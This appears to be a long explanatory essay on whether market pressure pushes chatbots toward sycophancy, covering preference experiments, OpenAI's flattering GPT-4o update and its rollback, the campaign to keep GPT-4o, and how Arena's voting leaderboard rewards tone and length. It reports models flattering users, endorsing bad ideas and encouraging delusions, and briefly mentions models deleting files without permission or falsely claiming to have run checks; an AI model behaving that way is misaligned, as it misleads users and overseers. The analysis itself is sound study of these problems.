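The levelling-off is less certain than the early rise. The researchers scored a reply as balanced if it gave no reasons on either side, which happened in about a quarter of cases. This pulls every model's score towards the middle and could hide a change. They also judged only the first reply to questions about topics such as lotteries and savings. A model could have become more flattering about people's marriages over the same period without affecting these scores.

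The comparison also counts every model equally, regardless of how many people use it. It covers models as developers access them, without the memory of past chats that many products now have. In Bhattacharjee's tests, that memory increased inappropriate agreement.

If the levelling-off is real, users may have as much flattery as they want, or developers may be holding it down because of bad publicity. In the first case, flattery would stay where it is without any effort by developers, but in the second it could start rising again once they stopped worrying about the publicity.

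### Do people have a favourite level?

The experiments' results are compatible if, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, existing models already flatter users about as much as users like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants would then have little to gain from more flattery, while Cheng's and Ibrahim's were choosing between roughly the usual amount and much less.

| Researchers | Less flattering chatbot | More flattering chatbot | What people preferred |
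|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told users they were wrong | Approved about as often as commercial models | The approving one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, or challenging | Instructed to support the user | The supportive one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Typical of current models | More flattering than any of 54 others | The typical one, slightly |

But a different favourite level of flattery would fit Cheng's and Ibrahim's results equally well. Suppose the flattery level is 0 for a chatbot that condemns the user, 1 for a neutral one, 3 for a typical product and 4 for one with extra flattery. Suppose also that people's liking for a chatbot falls with the square of its distance from their favourite level. The table shows the results for two possible favourites, again with invented numbers, and with the condemning chatbot's liking score set to zero in both cases.

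| Chatbot | Liking if the favourite level is 3 | Liking if the favourite level is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral (1) | 5 | 9 |
| Typical product (3) | 9 | 21 |
| Extra flattery (4) | 8 | 24 |

In both columns, people prefer a typical product to a neutral or condemning chatbot. The columns differ only on extra flattery, which would be slightly unpopular if people's favourite level were 3 but preferred if it were 5. Finding out which is right requires comparing a typical chatbot with a more flattering one. Only Conlon and Schwardmann made that comparison, and their tasks were mostly about money and probabilities.

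Someone deciding how much to invest may prefer a flattery level of 3, while someone who has just fallen out with her mother may prefer 5. Chatbot Arena voters preferred agreement most strongly when the user was making an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, so people may want more agreement on personal matters. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery could have stronger effects on decisions that involve people's identity or pride.

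Ibrahim's experiment compared a model instructed to flatter with a version that had the flattery taken out, to isolate the effect of active agreement. It didn't include an ordinary chatbot, so we don't know whether people discussing their own problems would have chosen GPT-4o as it normally behaves over either version.

Complaints about the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggest that there is a limit to how much flattery people want in everyday use too. But people who complain in public may prefer less flattery than the average user.

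### Some flattery is more welcome than the rest

The idea of a single favourite level also assumes that flattery is one thing, which a developer can turn up or down. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people across three studies read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups:

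- **Uncritical agreement:** supporting the user's view without questioning it.
- **Obsequiousness:** excessive flattery and eagerness to please.
- **Excitement:** enthusiasm about the conversation.

Readers tended to think well of chatbots that seemed excited and badly of those that seemed obsequious. Their reactions to uncritical agreement were mixed. These findings are correlations. The readers were also judging replies to someone else, and fawning is easier to notice when it is directed at a stranger than at you.

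If the pattern also holds for people's own conversations, it offers another explanation for Conlon and Schwardmann's result. Their extra instruction made the chatbot both more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 tasks. People may have liked the agreement but disliked the flattery, leaving a small negative effect overall. A developer that tried many candidate models might find one that agreed just as readily but flattered less, and users might prefer it to today's chatbots.

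If models already flatter at the level users like most, users' choices will keep flattery roughly where it is. But if users dislike only clumsy flattery, their choices would favour flattery that is harder to notice. A test that counted compliments would then show improvement even if the model had become no better at telling people they were wrong. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of points that supported the user's leaning predicted people's decisions better than the compliments did.

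Warmth is hard to separate from sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues found that people who saw a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to see it as more empathetic. Earlier work cited by Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic.

Averages can also hide disagreement between users. If 40% of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had wanted more flattery and slightly over 40% had wanted less, the average effect would have been about as small as the one they found. Ibrahim's participants were clearly divided, since the least popular chatbot was still the first choice of one in five. A company can give each group what it likes by letting users pick their chatbot's personality. That would help people who want criticism get it, but most of Ibrahim's participants chose the flattering version even though neutral and challenging ones were available.

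### Nobody paid, and nobody cancelled

None of these researchers measured what people pay for or which products they stop using. Cheng's participants only said how likely they were to return. People who mean to come back often don't, so a developer can't infer from a 0.61-point increase on that scale how many subscribers it would gain. Conlon and Schwardmann acted on the choice of one participant in a hundred, but it only determined which chatbot that person used for one more short conversation.

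The three-week experiment comes closest to measuring retention. About 84% of the people with a chatbot finished all 12 conversations, and those with the neutral or challenging version weren't significantly more likely to drop out. This is only weak evidence that a company could flatter less without losing users. The researchers paid people for taking part and added up to $10 for finishing, so even someone who found the challenging chatbot tiresome had a good reason to return. They also assigned each person a chatbot, so nobody could switch to a rival.

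Three weeks is also too short to show whether people would leave a chatbot if they came to regret its advice months later. A developer could lose customers who would have seemed satisfied in all of these experiments.

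## GPT-4o: what happened when user approval decided a release

In April 2025, OpenAI tried out several new versions of GPT-4o on some of its customers and released the one they liked best. Within days it withdrew that version because it flattered people too much. These customers were using a real product and could complain or leave, so the case offers evidence that the experiments couldn't. But much of what outsiders know about it comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously and made claims that go beyond OpenAI's own account.

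### How the update came to flatter

To develop an update, OpenAI separately tests many small changes to training, then combines them into one candidate model. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, the April candidate combined changes to how it used user feedback, how ChatGPT remembered past chats and how recent its data was. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested alone.

The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company didn't explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

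Several harmless-looking changes can add up to a harmful one. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues describe, training favours whichever reply has the higher total reward. Suppose the primary signal puts a blunt reply 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering reply 0.4 points. If the base model is equally likely to give either reply, and training favours rewards strongly (β = 4), the results are:

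| Changes included | Flattering reply's lead in reward | Share of replies that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 2% |
| One | −0.6 | 8% |
| Two | −0.2 | 31% |
| All three | +0.2 | 69% |

A developer that tested each change alone would see flattery rise to 8% and might accept that in return for other benefits. It would have to test the changes together for flattery to discover that the rate rises to 69%.

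The numbers are invented, and not all of the real changes were rewards. Memory, for example, gives the model more information about the user. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general. OpenAI also called its whole explanation an early assessment.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, summarising *Wall Street Journal* reporting, adds that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to GPT-4o. All these accounts agree that users' approval influenced the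 model's training before it influenced OpenAI's decision to release it.

### The version that test users preferred

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these versions with some users.

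Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. Return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. He said in an interview that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among staff who cared more about research.

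If the employees are right, the result casts some doubt on the view that return visits are a good sign of usefulness. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a version that tempts people to stay too long should eventually lose them, but HH attracted more daily visits. However, neither OpenAI nor the reporters say how large the difference was or how long the test lasted, and people may not have had time to find out whether HH's advice was good.

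The test was also a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval. OpenAI had trained the candidate model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, which are among the measures it looks at in A/B tests. A good result could confirm that the training had worked, but not that approval was the right thing to train for.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, provided a more independent check by trying HH out by hand. A member told the reporters that HH felt off. It prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's account is broadly similar but differs on what the testers noticed.

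| Claim | OpenAI's account | Employees' accounts to the *Times* |
|---|---|---|
| Test users liked the update | Yes | Yes (four employees) |
| Test users came back daily more often | Not mentioned | Yes (four employees) |
| Expert testers had doubts | Some said it felt slightly off | Yes (one member of the team) |
| Testers recognised the problem as sycophancy | They didn't explicitly flag it | They created a Slack channel to discuss it (three employees) |

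What OpenAI should have learned depends on the last row. If nobody recognised the sycophancy, a test for it would probably have prevented the release. If the testers recognised it and managers still went with the users' reactions, the main problem was how much weight the managers gave each kind of evidence. A test might have helped even then, because a bad score is harder to dismiss than a colleague's impression. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

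OpenAI acknowledges that it released the update because test users had responded well, and that this was "the wrong call". This admission is strong evidence for the third premise of the market argument, that developers choose models by what people like. It is weaker evidence for the fourth premise, that rivals force them to, because OpenAI could have kept the existing version of GPT-4o while it investigated the testers' doubts.

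### Four days in April

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. Someone asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another person asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived, and ChatGPT said they might be closer to that than they realised.

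By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Users' complaints support the view that flattery can lose a developer its users' goodwill. But OpenAI reversed the release before many people could have cancelled a subscription or settled on a rival, so we can't tell from it whether users would have left. OpenAI says it was watching early usage and internal signals as well as users' feedback, so the complaints may not have been its only reason for acting.

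The complainers were also less representative of ChatGPT's users than the people in the A/B test, assuming OpenAI picked its test users at random. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If 98% of them had liked HH and 2% had hated it, the A/B test would still have favoured HH, but 10 million people would have hated it, easily enough to fill social media with complaints. So a self-selected group caught what OpenAI came to regard as a mistake, although the more representative test group had preferred HH.

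The users who complained may have disliked flattery more than other people, but they could also recognize it more easily. Test users were asking their own questions, and someone who hopes her business plan is good can't easily tell whether praise for it is deserved. The users who complained asked questions with obvious answers, such as whether a soggy cereal café was a good idea. By posting the replies, they made the flattery visible to people who might not have noticed it in their own chats.

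This kind of correction works best when a model's behaviour is ridiculous. A version that praised only plausible business ideas would still have misled people, but they would have had little reason to post about it.

### The version that came back

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, describes the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, which OpenAI had first released in late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), Sam Altman complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic and annoying. Those updates would include GG, so his post supports their report.

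OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. A developer releases a whole model, so users can get an unwelcome trait with a useful one. Users who came back to GG for help with their code would have made the whole model look successful, including its flattery.

After the public complained, OpenAI removed the most conspicuous flattery but left some of the rest. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, or whether a less sycophantic version would have prevented it.

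Harm this rare would be hard to detect in an A/B test. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test on 100,000 people, that would be about 70. If the chatbot encouraged their delusions and all 70 began coming back every day, the test would record a tiny improvement in daily return visits.

OpenAI promised in its April statement to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice that people come to regret, but it would help less when a user stays deluded and satisfied.

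### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* lists "minimizing sycophancy" among the new model's advances. The company later said it had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of chatbots' behaviour over whole conversations, found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app and pushed back more. However, GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply and was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back.

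Many users were furious about the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Other users complained that OpenAI had broken their workflows, or suspected it was sending their questions to cheaper models. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

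OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5 to use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. OpenAI said its internal tests found no increase in flattery, but a model that says "good question" more often will presumably say it about some ordinary questions.

The complaints in April were about too much flattery, while many in August were about too little warmth. OpenAI gave in within days both times. Public complaints can therefore push a company towards a more pleasing model as readily as towards a more honest one. The outcome depends partly on who feels strongly enough to post.

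People campaigned to keep GPT-4o for both emotional and practical reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, such as seeing it as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both. One person used it as a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow.

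Lai also found that the loss of choice helped turn personal grievances into a collective protest. Some paying customers objected less to GPT-5 than to OpenAI choosing a model for them. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the campaign by theme. About 15% concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% OpenAI's response and whether people could trust it. Campaigning accounted for 11%, and users' rights and AI governance accounted for 10%.

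The campaign was therefore at most partly a demand for flattery. Someone who wants to keep a tool that works has a reasonable complaint, even if the tool is sycophantic. But people also missed GPT-4o's warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments suggest that a supportive chatbot can make people feel understood without giving them more useful advice.

The posts are also a poor guide to how many people felt this way. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, averaging about four posts each. People may also exaggerate grief or anger for an audience, and users who preferred GPT-5 had much less reason to start a hashtag.

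### "Code Orange" and "code red"

By October, OpenAI's managers were worried that GPT-5 wasn't popular enough. Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He said the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

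If the employees' account is accurate, this is the best evidence in the GPT-4o case for the market argument's fourth premise. OpenAI had made its chatbot less sycophantic and believed that this version was failing to attract people while rivals were gaining on it. But this is evidence only of what the managers believed. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides flattery, and OpenAI's rivals were improving their own products, so nobody can tell from the memo how many users OpenAI lost by flattering less.

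A target for daily users can also be met in different ways. OpenAI could make ChatGPT better at maths or more enjoyable to talk to. A spokesperson told the *Times* that the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and repeated its view that return visits are a sign of usefulness. OpenAI could have read HH's test results in April the same way.

In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company prepared to relax some restrictions. Users could choose from personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". These options let people who dislike warmth avoid it, but also let those most susceptible to flattery ask for more.

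In December, Altman declared a "code red" in the memo that called for "better use of user signals", and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that those signals included one-click feedback from users, rather than professionals' evaluations of the chatbot's replies. They write that relying on such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but that Altman now thought the company had dealt with the worst of the problem and could enjoy the benefits of using it.

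An unnamed person who had worked on the model told the reporters that the approach had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users on OpenAI's internal dashboards. If so, OpenAI had a strong temptation to use it again. But this is only one person's account, and several things changed in ChatGPT over the same period, so flattery may not explain the whole increase.

There is better evidence for the memo itself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the "code red" through its own unnamed sources. It also cites a report by the news site The Information, based on the memo, that Altman had asked staff to delay work on advertising. This suggests that at that point he wanted more or happier users for their own sake, not simply to show them more ads.

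OpenAI had never stopped using such signals. GPT-5 launched with a router, a system that decides which model answers each question. OpenAI continuously trains it on which replies people prefer, when they switch models, and measured correctness. Users' reactions could therefore influence which model answered them even between major releases. Including correctness is a sensible safeguard, but it helps little with questions that have no checkable answer.

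### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it did. Business and education customers could use the model inside custom chatbots until 3 April, and developers could continue to build on it.

The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's appeal, because free users couldn't choose the model. If subscribers made up about 8.5% of users, as later figures indicate, a little over 1% of subscribers were choosing GPT-4o on a given day, and they had to pick it over a newer default model. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people.

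GPT-4o's successors may also have satisfied some of the users who had wanted it back. OpenAI writes that feedback from these users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including the models' personality and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm. So a small group of devoted customers influenced models that hundreds of millions of people later used, though Lai's sample makes it doubtful that the group's views were typical of other users.

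OpenAI may have had reasons besides low usage for retiring GPT-4o. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Decoder, officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. In October, Altman had promised to keep it available to paying adults. More than 20,000 people signed petitions as the retirement approached. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users decided to recreate it for themselves.

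OpenAI released HH against its testers' advice because users liked it. Ten months later, it withdrew GPT-4o even though some users loved it. By then, few people used GPT-4o daily and OpenAI faced lawsuits over it, so the company probably had less to lose by withdrawing it than it would have had by rejecting HH. The withdrawal still shows that a developer can act against the wishes of its most devoted users.

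### Where OpenAI's later models stand

The available tests suggest that OpenAI's newer models are not getting worse, so the pressure to grow does not seem to have simply pushed the company back towards flattery. Digital Trends cites research by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

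*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several exchanges, rates Sol less favorably but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, more favorably. It scores models on 390 samples for sycophancy and 110 for whether they give validation when appropriate. The researchers also tried telling models to stick to the facts, and looked for a prompt that did well on both measures.

| Model and prompt | Failed by being sycophantic | Failed on appropriate validation |
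|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, baseline | 53.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, factual | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, baseline | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, factual | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best prompt | 8.2% | 0.0% |

Astra failed about half as often as Sol, and the most severe failures fell from 50 samples to 12. Both models failed most often by giving in to user pressure. A single benchmark can't establish a trend, and these rates depend on which conversations the researchers chose.

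The factual prompt made both models much less sycophantic but also worse at giving people validation they deserved. That resembles the complaint about GPT-5 in August 2025, that OpenAI had removed the warmth along with the flattery. With the best prompt, Astra avoided most of the sycophancy and never failed to give appropriate validation. So a developer may be able to restore much of the warmth people missed in GPT-4o without its sycophancy, but it can't confirm that it has done so with an A/B test that measures only approval and return visits.

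## What public voting leaderboards select for

Unlike A/B tests, public leaderboards compare different companies' models, and anyone can see the results. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Its voters don't know which model wrote which answer, so they can judge only the text.

### From one vote to a rating

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's voters, describes how a contest, or "battle", works. A visitor types a question, and the site picks two models, A and B, to answer it. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

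Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that faced stronger opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, π:

chance that i beats j = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A model twice as strong as its opponent wins two battles in three. The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them into ratings, R, on a scale like the one used in chess, where π is proportional to 10^(R/400). The formula then becomes:

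chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

In the ranking for 9–15 November 2026 (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1526 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came 24th with 1485. With a gap of 41 points, the top model should win about 56 of every 100 battles against the 24th, counting a tie as half a win (1 / (1 + 10^(−41/400)) ≈ 0.56). Its lead over the second-placed model was 4 points, well within the margin of error.

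The models' scores are so close that winning six more votes in a hundred could move a model up more than twenty places, whether it wins them with better reasoning or a more cheerful tone.

### The two versions of Llama 4

When Meta launched its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it reported an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", in an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, The Decoder (2025) reported on 12 April.

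LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 of the battles and tightened its rules, according to the statement Willison reproduced. A Meta spokesperson called the model "a chat optimized version we experimented with" (The Verge Today, *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*).

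The experimental version seems to have been chattier and more expressive. In a later analysis, Arena listed it among models known for "strong stylistic and emotional appeal", and it dropped in the rankings once the site corrected for formatting, tone and emojis.

The released model did fairly well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 models at its release, on an index that combines benchmark results and uses no votes. The index covers different models from LMArena, so 15th place on one isn't directly comparable to 32nd on the other. The Decoder also cautions that score differences on LMArena are often marginal, so a drop of 30 places can look more dramatic than it is.

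Even so, Meta could use the voters' preferences to advertise Llama 4 without giving them the model they preferred.

### Publishing only the best result

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. Developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, so they had a stake in the outcome.

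Each score depends partly on luck, because a model may happen to get easy questions or generous voters. The best of many scores is therefore likely to be a lucky one. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

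LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. It also disputes a simulation in which testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. The researchers had chosen how much the versions' scores varied, which determined the size of the gain. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

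That estimate is plausible as the effect of luck alone. In the November 2026 ranking, a model with about 4,300 votes had a margin of error of ±10 points. With margins that wide, the luckiest of 50 identical models would score 11 or 12 points too high.

But a version can also come top because voters prefer it, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, since testing "helps providers identify their best models". Testing does that if the version voters prefer is also the most helpful, rather than the most flattering.

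The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated privilege for a few companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer can enter as many versions as LMArena has room for. It promised to mark some heavily tested models' scores as provisional until those models received 2,000 new votes.

Developers can also learn from the questions people ask on the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. To see how useful such data could be, they trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They then used GPT-4o to compare the three versions' answers to 500 questions from the site with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

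| Share of training data from the site | Win rate against Llama | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that an AI judge and a fixed set of questions can't stand in for its voters, which is a fair objection to using the gain to predict a model's rating. Still, the training made the model much better at one kind of question without improving its general knowledge. The site's questions also aren't typical of everything people ask. In a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

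### Correcting for length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, began to separate what an answer says from how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that A wins = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each β is the logarithm of a model's strength, and σ again turns the total into a probability. Each z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is how much that difference sways voters. For length, z is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their sum, so that differences people are more likely to notice count for more. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a z of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33.

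The calculation attributes some of a wordy model's wins to the length of its replies, which lowers the model's strength score, β. Length had a much larger effect than headings, bold text or lists. Arena later added emojis and tone to the calculation, using a language model to label the tone of each chatbot's replies from "very negative" to "very positive".

| Correction | Models that fell | Models that rose |
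|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | GPT-4o-mini, Grok-2-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus, Llama-3.1-405B |
| Length, formatting, emojis and tone | Grok-3, experimental Llama 4 Maverick | Claude 3.7 |

These changes were large enough that GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard questions.

Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That is a 100-point gap on the rating scale, more than twice the gap between first and 24th place in November 2026. Better models may also be more cheerful, so tone probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena's likely explanation is that some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the result.

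Correcting for length can penalise a model for being useful, since a long answer may win because it explains its reasoning. The corrections can also miss flattery. Arena instructed the language model that labels tone to ignore what the user wrote, so its labels don't reflect whether praise is deserved. A calm reply assuring someone that a terrible plan is sound would be labelled neutral. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the site's voters prefer agreement on invalid moral claims, and none of these corrections accounts for that preference.

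Other leaderboards make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. GPT-5 Chat led it on 20 September 2025, weeks after ChatGPT users protested that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's warmth. People comparing two answers may want something different from people who have just lost a familiar chatbot.

### Whether voters reward correct answers

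In July 2026, Arena published a check of more than 2 million factual claims from its battles. AI search agents looked up each claim and estimated the chance that it was true. In ordinary text battles, answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If mistakes occurred independently, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Mistakes probably cluster in some answers, so the real share may be lower, but accuracy could still matter in what must be many of the votes.

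Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate, and Arena calls preference and accuracy "largely orthogonal", meaning that one does little to predict the other. Most of the top models lose points when accuracy counts for more. Preference scores have risen at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models have also steadily become more accurate. Google's most accurate models are still the old Gemini 2.5 series.

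Arena's July analysis indicates that Claude Opus 4.8 was more accurate than earlier Opus models, but in November's ranking by votes it came 27th, while Opus 4.6 came sixth. With a gap of 21 points, voters would be expected to prefer Opus 4.6 about 53% of the time. The two models differ in other ways, so accuracy may have nothing to do with the gap, but Opus 4.8's greater accuracy wasn't enough to put it ahead.

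Accuracy isn't the same as helpfulness. A model that refuses to answer makes no false claims, but voters are right to mark it down. Arena's accuracy measure also relies on AI systems to check the facts, and it leaves out anything they can't look up, including most personal advice.

Voters might miss factual errors, or notice them and not mind much. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Having judges rate accuracy separately from other qualities improved AI judges' assessments of accuracy but made no significant difference to those of crowdworkers, which suggests that many people didn't spot the errors.

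Surge AI, which sells training data for AI models and has a commercial interest in criticising free votes, gives an example from LMArena. A voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one over an answer that correctly said they differ. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area, so anyone who followed the winning answer would probably have discovered the error while baking. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often voters prefer wrong answers.

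Voters may be more likely to reward better models when they can check the work. On Arena's web page ranking, where people can try out the pages, the first model led the fifth by 74 points in November, enough to win about 60% of head-to-head votes. On the text ranking, the first model led the fifth by 22 points, enough to win about 53%. The wider gap for web pages fits this view, but the models may also differ more in web design than in writing.

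### How companies use the votes in 2026

The leaderboard has become a large business. LMArena (2026) said in January that OpenAI, Google and xAI all use its evaluations to improve their models, including how well they match users' preferences. It sells such evaluations to AI companies, and says its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June. It therefore earns money from companies it ranks, though it would have little to sell if people stopped trusting the rankings.

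Companies can also train models directly on votes. In October, Arena reported using 5 million votes, along with written criteria, to train an image generator, which rose to second place on Arena's own image ranking. A company could do the same with votes on text.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that the site now turns some ordinary chats into battles partway through and counts those users' votes. These battles tend to involve longer and harder questions, which probably makes them more like everyday work. But voters in them favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrects for both biases.

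Arena has also added rankings that don't depend on preference alone. Visitors can switch on a version of the text ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%. Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks, uses signals such as whether people download the files a model makes or have to correct the model. The Alignment Index, introduced in October, tracks failures such as deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have run checks. A developer that cares about these rankings has less reason to make a model that only sounds good, but the original ranking by votes still brings publicity.

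### What one vote can reveal

Suppose a voter asks how to clean her coffee machine. One answer confidently recommends vinegar, and the other warns that vinegar could damage the seals on some models. She can judge which answer is clearer and which one addresses her question, but she votes before cleaning the machine, so she can't know which answer would have kept it working. More votes wouldn't solve this, any more than a bigger A/B test would.

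The ratings also can't show whether models in general are improving, because they only compare one model with another. Adding 100 points to every rating leaves every predicted win rate the same. If every company made its chatbot more flattering, and this made voters like them all more by the same amount, the rankings wouldn't change. More votes for "both are bad" might reveal a general decline, but *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters' standards have been rising, which could also increase those votes.

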